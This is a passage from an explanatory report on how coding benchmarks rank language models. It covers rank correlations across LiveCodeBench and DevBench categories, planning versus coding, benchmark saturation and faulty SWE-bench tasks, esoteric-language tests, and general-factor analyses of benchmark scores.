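The wide range of models may also have raised the correlations, but the weakest models don't account for all of the agreement. Among the ten models best at writing code, rho between writing code and test output prediction is still 0.92. It falls to 0.66 among the top six, mostly because Claude 3 Opus ranks sixth at writing code but third at test output prediction.

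Claude 3 Opus trailed one version of GPT-4 Turbo on writing code but led it by 58.7% to 55.7% on predicting test outputs. That lead is about one standard error, and a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 66.1%. The difference between question types is clearer for Mistral Large and Claude 3 Sonnet. Mistral Large scored 24.0% on writing code and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 25.0%, but Mistral Large led by 46.5% to 34.1% on predicting test outputs.

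Different instructions can change how models rank, even within one question type. When models had to predict a program's output without working through the steps, GPT-4 scored 44.3% and GPT-4o scored 39.1%. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 64.8% and GPT-4o scored 91.0%.

### Six kinds of code completion

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) based *DevBench* on records of over a billion code completions, the suggestions an editor offers while a programmer types. They studied where programmers rejected or heavily edited these suggestions and sorted the difficult cases into six categories. Three language models then wrote new tasks in each category, and human reviewers removed unsuitable ones. The model being tested sees the code before a gap, and often the code after it, and must fill the gap so that the program passes hidden tests.

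The benchmark has 1,800 tasks, with 50 for each category in each of six programming languages. These are the pass@1 scores of the nine models, averaged over the languages:

| Model | Extending patterns | Inferring purpose | Completing syntax | Little context | Using libraries | Code and English | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.8 | 37.6 | 51.4 | 54.2 | 37.5 | 31.5 | 43.5 |
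| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.4 | 55.5 | 32.4 | 48.0 | 34.5 | 29.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.4 | 40.1 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.6 | 49.9 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 22.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.3 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 27.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 38.9 | 45.5 | 25.7 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 21.3 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 25.3 | 16.3 | 29.1 | 40.3 | 32.7 | 25.5 | 28.2 |
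| GPT-5.4 Nano | 23.4 | 15.4 | 27.7 | 41.1 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.7 | 16.1 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 13.8 | 18.0 |

In one task on inferring purpose, the model must write the function that activates a subscription in a program where subscriptions can be pending, active, paused or cancelled. The model should notice and use an existing helper that rejects forbidden changes and keeps a log. A task on using libraries depends more on knowing a particular tool, such as the C# notation for taking the last three items of a list.

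Kumarappan and colleagues correlated the category scores across 54 data points, each representing one model in one language. Rho averaged 0.44 over the 15 pairs of categories. It was lowest between using libraries and inferring purpose (0.16) and highest between inferring purpose and extending patterns (0.74).

Kumarappan and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. Two components captured about 77% of the variance and three about 87%, which they interpret as evidence of two or three dimensions of ability rather than one. The percentages give this some support, since two components would capture only about 63% and three about 72% if one ability plus unrelated noise produced a correlation of 0.44 between every pair of categories. But the number of components needed to reach some percentage isn't a count of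 abilities, and nine models provide little evidence for such a count. They describe the correlations as a diagnostic rather than a formal model of coding ability.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement noise. If a benchmark's scores have a variance of 100 and 30 of that is noise, its reliability is 0.7. Noise that is unrelated between two tests doesn't change their covariance on average, but it does increase the standard deviation of each. Since Pearson's *r* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, it shrinks:

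$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here *R* is the reliability of each test. If both reliabilities are 0.7, the square root of their product is also 0.7, and an observed correlation of 0.44 implies a true correlation of 0.44/0.7, or about 0.63. The 0.7 is only an assumption, and the true correlation would be 0.49 with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.88 with reliabilities of 0.5. The formula is exact for Pearson's *r* but only approximate for rho.

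Noise has little effect on LiveCodeBench's correlations. Jain and colleagues estimate that the choice of problems moves a code-writing score by 1 or 2 points, while the standard deviation across the 33 models is 9.7 points. Even if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of the code-writing scores is 1 − 2²/9.7², or about 0.96. The formula for correcting a correlation for noise also assumes that the noise in one test is unrelated to the noise in the other. LiveCodeBench's question types share problems, so they share some of the noise, which raises the correlations between them.

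DevBench's scores for a single category in a single language are noisy, because each is based on 50 tasks. The average score for using libraries is about 31%, and a score near that level has a standard error of up to 6.5 points. The nine models also differ little in this category. Their scores, averaged over languages, have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with 15.5 for inferring purpose. The scores for using libraries are therefore probably among the least reliable, which may be why the two lowest correlations, 0.16 and 0.17, both involve that category.

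### Combining the languages

Because DevBench's correlations keep the languages separate, each model appears six times and the 54 data points aren't independent. The correlations also mix differences between languages with differences between models. If library tasks are easy and syntax tasks are hard in one language, that lowers the correlation between the two categories, even if every model is equally good at both.

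A language that a model handles badly can have the opposite effect, because it lowers all six scores together. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54.1% of the Python tasks but 9.9% of the C# tasks. Mistral Medium 3.5 solved 40.1% of the C++ tasks and none of the C# tasks. The C# result looks more like a testing fault than a lack of ability, since a language model that judged the completions without running them gave Mistral's C# code 9.26 out of 10.

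Averaging over the languages gives one score per model in each category, based on 300 tasks instead of 50. Rho computed from the nine rows of the score table is mostly much higher:

| Pair of categories | 54 model-language pairs | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Using libraries and inferring purpose | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Using libraries and extending patterns | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Code and English, and inferring purpose | 0.38 | 0.25 |
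| Little context and completing syntax | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Inferring purpose and extending patterns | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the inferring purpose category. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3.5 take the top three places there, although Llama and Mistral rank fourth and sixth overall. Without that category, the average rho over the other ten pairs is 0.85, close to LiveCodeBench's figures. Dropping a category after seeing the results biases the average toward agreement, and with nine models a single rho must reach about 0.7 to be significant. Still, the comparison suggests that the 0.44 overstates how differently the categories rank the models.

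DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks, but Kumarappan and colleagues found no significant advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the task. Such an advantage therefore seems unlikely to explain the odd category. The rankings on each model's tasks also correlated at 0.91 or more, which shows that a third of the benchmark, about 600 tasks, is enough for a fairly stable overall ranking.

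### Planning a solution and writing it

LiveCodeBench and DevBench compare finished answers, but a model can fail a contest problem by choosing the wrong method or by programming the right one badly. To separate these causes, *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 83 contest problems under three conditions. The models wrote a program directly, wrote a plan in ordinary language and then a program, or wrote a program from a plan by an expert on the problem.

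On average, the models solved 23.2% of the problems when they programmed directly, 23.1% when they first wrote their own plan, and 37.7% when they were given an expert's plan. So planning was a major obstacle, but most problems remained unsolved even with a correct plan. On the hardest third of the problems, expert plans raised the average only from 8.0% to 16.5%.

The expert plans also changed the order near the top. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36 problems directly and 60 with an expert's plan, while o3 went from 43 to 53. Planning seems to have held Gemini back more, while programming held o3 back more. Each lead is only seven problems, so either could be due to chance.

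The order of all 19 models hardly changed when they were given an expert's plan, with a rho of 0.96 between the scores with and without it. Part of this agreement is again built in, because the model has to write the program in both conditions. Scores without a plan also ranged very widely, from 3.6% to 67.5%.

A programming contest expert checked 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for one contest. Of the 15 correct plans, 12 led to a program that passed, and none of the seven incorrect plans did. Success in coding depended so heavily on having a correct plan that planning and coding scores would rise together even if the two steps required different abilities.

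Hadhoud and colleagues also gave three models plans written by stronger ones, and each did at least as well as it had with its own plans. In some cases, the model given the plans solved more problems than the model that wrote them. One model can therefore plan better than another but program worse, and a single contest score doesn't measure the two skills separately.

### Explaining problems and testing programs

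In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) scored models on three tasks for each of 200 contest problems: explaining how to solve it, writing the program, and producing test cases. A language model graded the explanations against official ones. Models that explained well also tended to code well, although coding scores were usually lower than explanation scores, by up to about 20 percentage points.

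Models' scores for explaining and coding fell steadily as problems got harder, but their test-writing scores were lowest on medium problems and higher on the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that medium problems have more special cases to catch, while the hardest depend more on finding the right algorithm. The models wrote considerably better tests when given a correct program, but barely better ones when given a detailed human explanation.

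This result need not conflict with the strong correlation between test output prediction and writing code in LiveCodeBench, because the two testing tasks require different things. LiveCodeBench supplies an input, and the model must work out the correct output, which largely means solving the problem. In *Coding Triangle*, the model supplies the inputs and the official solution computes the outputs. The model succeeds if its inputs expose every incorrect program in a collection of human attempts, so anticipating mistakes matters more than finding the answer.

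*Coding Triangle* shows that a problem's difficulty affects test writing differently, but this doesn't establish that models rank differently on test writing. Its main comparison covers only four models, too few for a useful rank correlation. Le and colleagues compared model rankings on test writing and bug fixing, with mixed results.

### Two models with nearly the same total

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 0.2 points apart on DevBench overall, but their scores in individual categories differ widely. DeepSeek leads by 11.6 points on extending patterns and by 17.9 on inferring purpose, but trails by 19 on completing syntax (32.4% against 51.4%). With 300 tasks per category, the syntax gap is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

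Kumarappan and colleagues illustrate the gap with a C++ task in which the model must finish one function and add a second that the rest of the program calls. DeepSeek wrote a correct line for the first function but neither closed it nor added the second, so the program didn't compile. GPT-5.5 completed both functions. This task can't explain the whole gap, because the other seven models failed it in the same way, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, still scored 45.7% on syntax.

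DeepSeek's syntax answers passed far less often than GPT-5.5's, even though they were slightly more similar to the reference solutions on average (0.71 against 0.67). Kumarappan and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek relies more on memorised patterns than on understanding. A simpler explanation is possible, since code that lacks one closing line can be almost identical to the reference and still fail every test.

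The category scores are useful to someone choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, because the overall scores give almost no reason to prefer either. The correlations between categories wouldn't show how these two models differ. Extending patterns and completing syntax have a rho of 0.73 across the nine models, even though DeepSeek beats GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on one and loses by a wider margin on the other.

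## What a nearly solved benchmark hides

Two models can also have nearly the same total score because a benchmark has become too easy for both. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The order in which it ranks those models is then mostly due to chance.

### Why gaps shrink near the ceiling

A simple model that exam designers use explains the effect. It gives each language model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b* on the same scale, and sets the chance of success at

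$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. As its ability rises above the difficulty, its chance of success climbs toward 100% along a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The table gives the expected scores of four models on three benchmarks. Within each benchmark, all tasks are equally difficult.

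| Ability | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 2.5 | Difficulty 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50.0% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 88.1% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 62.2% | 1.8% |

The last two models differ by one unit of ability in every column. If each benchmark has 500 tasks, the stronger model solves about 122 more tasks than the weaker one at difficulty 2.5 (a gap of 24.5 points), but only about 6 more at difficulty −2 (1.1 points). Scores vary less by chance near the ceiling, so the standard error of the gap also falls, from 3.1 points to 0.7, but it shrinks much less than the gap does, proportionally. The gap is therefore about 8 standard errors on the harder benchmark and 1.6 on the easier one.

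For two models of nearly equal ability, the gap between their scores, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of *n* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of tasks and *p* is the models' approximate score. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. Separating two such models therefore takes about five times as many tasks at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

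Because real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, they can stop separating the leading models at scores well below 100%. If every leading model solves the same 400 of 500 tasks and almost never solves the other 100, they all score about 80% and hardly any task separates them.

### A high correlation with a random top

In the earlier example of twenty models, rho stayed high even with the top five in reverse order. If saturation leaves the order of those five entirely to luck, rho with the true ranking still averages 0.985.

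A nearly solved benchmark can hide even a real difference in ability. On 500 tasks of difficulty −2, a model of ability 3 solves on average only two more tasks than a model of ability 2.5, and the weaker model ties with or beats the stronger one about three times in ten.

Pearson's *r* can also mislead by being too low. Suppose a single ability determines scores, and seven models have abilities from −3 to 3, one unit apart. Their expected scores, which exclude luck, rank them identically on benchmarks of difficulty −2 and 2.5, so rho is 1. But *r* is only 0.69, because the weaker models differ mainly on the easy benchmark and the stronger ones mainly on the hard one. So a modest *r* between an easy and a hard coding benchmark doesn't show that they measure different abilities.

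### Tasks too hard for every model

In the column for difficulty 7, scores are near zero, whereas in the first column they are near the maximum. The two strongest models score 0.7% and 1.8%, and the gap between them is again about 1.6 standard errors. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated if its top models are statistically alike, and saturated only if they are also approaching its ceiling. A stagnated benchmark can separate the top models again once a new kind of model begins to solve its tasks.

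Even when scores are low, a harder set of tasks can separate models that an easier set can't. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were less than a point apart on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Deng and colleagues also tested them on 276 harder tasks from start-ups' private code, where Sonnet solved 9.1% and GPT-5 solved 15.7%, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors.

To estimate how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks, only some of which test coding. They compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

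$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the gap}}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. It was at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. But the formula doesn't account for a benchmark's score ceiling, so a high index can mean either saturation or stagnation.

The count also depends heavily on how the paper estimates the standard error. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, so the paper replaces the number of items with its square root to stop size from dominating the results. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks then count as about 22, and the formula gives an index of 0.78 (high saturation) for the scores of the six agents from early 2026. With all 500 tasks counted, the same scores give 0.004 (very low). Across the 60 benchmarks, the two methods gave similar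 rankings (rho = 0.92) but placed only 18% of benchmarks in the same saturation band. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

### Faulty tasks and the real ceiling

A benchmark's practical ceiling is lower than 100% if some of its tests reject correct answers. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark.

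In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the task never specified. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra behaviour. For example, the official fix for one task in the mathematics library SymPy repaired three problems, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

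These faults matter most when comparing the strongest models. Because o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, those tasks can do little to distinguish between models at least as strong as o3. Only 56 of the 138 tasks that might distinguish between them had no serious fault.

A model that solved every other task but none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so it passed at least 59 of the 82. The engineers may have overestimated how hard some of these tasks are to pass, and a model can sometimes guess what a test requires or recall it from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django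 had added this parameter around version 4.1.

A small advantage of this kind can decide first place. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 418 tasks with no known fault and model B solves 392, but B passes 12 more of the faulty tasks because it has memorized code from the projects. B then leads by four tasks. A model that solves 200 tasks stays far behind both, so the correlation across all models barely changes. If a second benchmark uses the same public projects, B may lead there too, and both benchmarks would then rank the wrong model first.

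OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent faults of this kind by adding written requirements to each task, naming the functions that the tests expected, and having people remove tests that were irrelevant or too broad. OpenAI's audit nevertheless judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined the code, the tests and earlier attempts at each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken.

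Some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro fail correct work because their descriptions are vague or misleading, or because their tests are too strict to accept a model's own way of solving the problem. Other tasks have tests that check too little, so a model that stops early can pass with incomplete work. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

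The best score on the public tasks, 80.3%, means passing 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 aren't broken. At least 105 of the passes therefore came from tasks they considered broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It had a commercial interest in doing so, since its own GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But its earlier audit had criticised SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had created itself.

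### Six agents in four unfamiliar languages

Giving the same agents a very different test may reveal differences that a benchmark hides. Sharma and colleagues tested the six agents from early 2026 on four esoteric programming languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single symbol. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any of four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

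Each agent received the same 80 problems in every language. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to converting Roman numerals. Earlier models had solved nearly all of them in Python or JavaScript, so the difficulty came from the language. The agent worked through the problems in a fixed order and could keep its files from one to the next. It had a reference guide to the language and could run its programs any number of times. It then had three chances to submit a program that passed all six hidden tests.

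The table shows the percentage of problems solved, next to each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
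| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The agents' scores differ by at most 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but by as much as 88.4 points on the esoteric average. Individual languages can still be too easy or too hard to separate some agents. The top three agents all solved every Whitespace problem, so Whitespace separates only the bottom three from one another. In Brainfuck, the top three are far apart, but the bottom three all scored 5% or 6%.

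Sharma and colleagues conclude that mainstream benchmarks compress differences in capability. The wide spread could also mean that the esoteric test measures an ability that SWE-bench Verified doesn't.

Inverting the logistic curve gives a rough check on how much of the contrast comes from a ceiling on SWE-bench Verified. It converts a score *p* into the distance between ability and difficulty, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, the best and worst scores on SWE-bench Verified are 0.37 units apart, while those on the esoteric average are almost 8 units apart. Lowering the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified to 83.6%, to allow for the faulty tasks, increases its spread to only about 1.1. Under this simple model, the ceiling therefore accounts for little of the contrast, though a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks could hide larger differences in ability.

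The esoteric test also seems to depend on a particular skill. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it themselves. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Giving three weaker agents a written description of the strategy helped little, but a small Python library for building generators, without any solutions, raised Sonnet from 12 to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Haiku rose only from 4 to 7.

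An agent that builds a working generator can reuse it on later problems, so one early success may lead to dozens more. The 80 results in a language therefore aren't independent, so the range from 5% to 98.8% on Brainfuck probably exaggerates how much the agents differ in general programming ability.

Kimi's results are the hardest to explain with a single ability. It scores 83.9% to Haiku's 41.2% on LiveCodeBench, but 31.3% to Haiku's 81.3% on Whitespace. But these figures may not describe the same model. Sharma and colleagues label the agent Kimi K2.5 but list its model identifier as kimi-k2-thinking. SWE-rebench, another coding benchmark, treats Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5 as separate models, with scores of 43.8% and 37.9%.

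The esoteric average has a rank correlation of 0.60 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.89 with Terminal-Bench 2.0. Leaving Kimi out hardly changes either figure. With six agents, only the 0.89 is statistically significant, and only barely. The 0.60 is partly noise, because the top three agents on SWE-bench Verified are too close to rank. If they had finished in the same order as on the esoteric test, the correlation would be 0.77.

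These agents' scores on Terminal-Bench, a mainstream benchmark, already spanned 33.3 points and put them in a similar order to the esoteric-language test. Both tests require an agent to run commands, read the results and adjust, so they may depend on a common skill that matters less in SWE-bench Verified. If so, Terminal-Bench was already measuring much of what the esoteric-language test measures.

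### Which benchmarks still separate the best models

By mid-2026, leading models were close to the ceiling of both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but they scored much lower on newer versions or harder benchmarks of the same kind. The table combines figures from R&D World's comparison, R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), and an OpenAI table that the software company Vellum reproduced. A dash means these sources give no score.

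| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 88.0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 84.3 | 42.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 82.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | – | 52.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | 55.8 |
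| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 57.7 |

A larger gap in points isn't always much stronger evidence, because scores near 75% are noisier than scores near 95%. Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 4.1 standard errors, and by 11.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 4.9 standard errors. SWE-bench Verified is nearly solved, but it still separates these two models. Neither benchmark separates Mythos 5 from Mythos Preview, which are just over one standard error apart on both.

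On Terminal-Bench 2.1, test conditions affect scores as much as the differences between leading models do. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% in Anthropic's test, but R&D World lists its score in OpenAI's report as 84.3%. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, with added safeguards, yet it scored 3.7 points lower in Anthropic's test.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaves much more room for improvement than version 2.1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on version 2.1 but 37.3% on version 4.0. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 57.7% on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found nearly the same gap in September, with 56% for Astra and 37% for Sol. A difference of about 20 points would stand out even on a benchmark with 89 tasks.

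FrontierCode, which requires solutions to meet the standards of professional code, was even further from its ceiling in June. The Decoder reports 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8. DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks, separates the newest models less well. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Sol by 74.1% to 72.7%, but Artificial Analysis found Sol ahead by 72% to 68%. A single score has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither gap is large enough to show which model is better at these tasks.

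Even a benchmark with room for higher scores may not identify the best model. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Establishing a lead that small from the two totals alone would take more than 5,000 tasks if each model attempted every task once. OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date, while Artificial Analysis gave both models 62 on its index of coding benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's software engineering index had Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164.

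In November, both companies released successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September figures no longer describe the newest models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports new high scores for Anthropic's models on several outside benchmarks.

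## The general factor in benchmark scores

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both combine several benchmarks into one index, which makes sense only if the benchmarks largely agree. Psychologists have studied whether human tests agree in this way for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed that the tests partly depend on a single general intelligence, which he called *g*.

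Language models show the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average Pearson's *r* of 0.82. A general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores, while estimates for language models range from about 50% to 90% or more. These figures describe how closely scores move together but don't explain why.

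### How principal component analysis works

The scores of the six agents from early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and LiveCodeBench are a small enough dataset to show how principal component analysis finds its weighted sums.

The first step is to put the benchmarks on a common scale. Subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives it a variance of 1, so the three have a total variance of 3. Write *z* for these standardized scores. The next step is to find the weights *w* that give the sum

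$$w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + w_3z_3, \qquad w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2=1$$

the largest possible variance across the six agents. Without the condition on the right, larger weights would always produce more variance.

The best weights depend only on the three correlations, which are 0.58, 0.61 and 0.73. The weights are 0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.59 for Terminal-Bench and 0.60 for LiveCodeBench. The resulting sum, called the first component, has a variance of 2.28, or 76% of the total. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first. It accounts for 15% of the total, and the third accounts for the remaining 9%.

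Because the weights are so similar, the first component is close to a plain average of the standardized scores. But Claude Haiku 4.5 alone accounts for almost two thirds of the component's variance, so it mostly separates one weak agent from five stronger ones.

The share of the first component follows almost directly from the average correlation. Suppose *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√*K* each. The plain sum of the standardized scores has a variance of *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*, and the weights divide this by *K*. Dividing by *K* again, for the total variance, gives

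$$\text{share of the first component} = \frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

For five benchmarks that correlate at 0.73, the first component's share of the variance is 3.92/5, or 78%. This figure follows from the correlation, so it isn't additional evidence for a single ability. The share would be at least 20% even if the five benchmarks were unrelated.

### How factor analysis differs

Principal component analysis makes no distinction between variation that benchmarks share and variation that belongs to only one of them. Factor analysis separates the two. With a single factor *g*, it assumes that each standardized score is

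$$z_j = \lambda_j\, g + u_j$$

Here λ is the benchmark's loading, which equals its correlation with the factor. The unique part *u* contains noise and anything else that affects only that benchmark. If the unique parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

For the six agents, the pairs of loadings must therefore multiply to 0.58, 0.61 and 0.73, which gives loadings of 0.70 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.83 for Terminal-Bench and 0.88 for LiveCodeBench. A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that comes from the factor, and the three shares average 65%. The first component's 76% is higher because it includes some of the variation unique to each benchmark.

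A single factor can almost always fit three benchmarks in this way, so the fit isn't evidence that one factor is enough. With more benchmarks, there are more correlations than loadings, and one factor may not reproduce all the correlations. Researchers then look for the closest fit. A common method, principal axis factoring, starts with a guess at how much of each benchmark's variation is shared with the others. It calculates loadings from that guess, uses the loadings to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers barely change.

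Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis repeatedly shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation between benchmarks, and recalculates the factors each time. Researchers keep a factor only if it is larger than nearly all those from the shuffled scores.

### One large factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed Artificial Analysis's scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

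Three of the ten benchmarks test coding. Their loadings on the general factor were 0.93 for LiveCodeBench, 0.92 for SciCode, which consists of programming problems from scientific research, and 0.83 for Terminal-Bench. The highest loading, 0.94, was for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Multiplying the loadings gives an implied correlation of 0.87 between LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond but only 0.77 between LiveCodeBench and Terminal-Bench, even though Terminal-Bench also tests coding.

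Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller first component, which explains about half the variance. Coding benchmarks again have weights similar to those of benchmarks in other subjects. Aider polyglot has a weight of 0.29 and SWE-bench Verified has 0.23, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.28 for a set of competition mathematics problems.

With a few dozen benchmarks, a first component that explains half the variance implies an average correlation slightly below 0.5. That is well below the median of 0.73 in Epoch AI's matrix of fifteen benchmarks. One likely reason is that the component analysis covers a more varied set, including video comprehension, computer games and mechanical design.

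The second component is only borderline significant by parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights are on agentic tasks, such as simulated office work (0.42) and operating a desktop computer (0.37 and 0.35). Its largest negative weights are on two tests of understanding video or images (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

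This factor suggests that models differ in more than overall strength, but it isn't a coding factor, since neither Aider polyglot nor SWE-bench Verified is among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights. Anthropic's models tend to do relatively well at long tasks that use tools and relatively badly at advanced mathematics.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer found the largest share, with the first component capturing 90% of the variance, but the sample was small. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, and the 90% figure covers only the 19 that had scores on all five main benchmarks. HumanEval was the only coding benchmark of the five, and its weight was almost the same as those of the other four.

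Part of the 90% comes from newer models doing better on everything. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024 as companies' models have become more specialized. To support this, Krakauer repeats the analysis within four periods, using four benchmarks: HumanEval, two mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH) and the general knowledge test MMLU. The fourth column below shows the result of applying the formula for equal correlations to each period's average.

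| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share Krakauer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The formula nearly reproduces the first three shares, so the component analysis adds little information beyond the average correlations. In the last period the correlations were uneven, and the first component explained a larger share by giving more weight to the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with one another.

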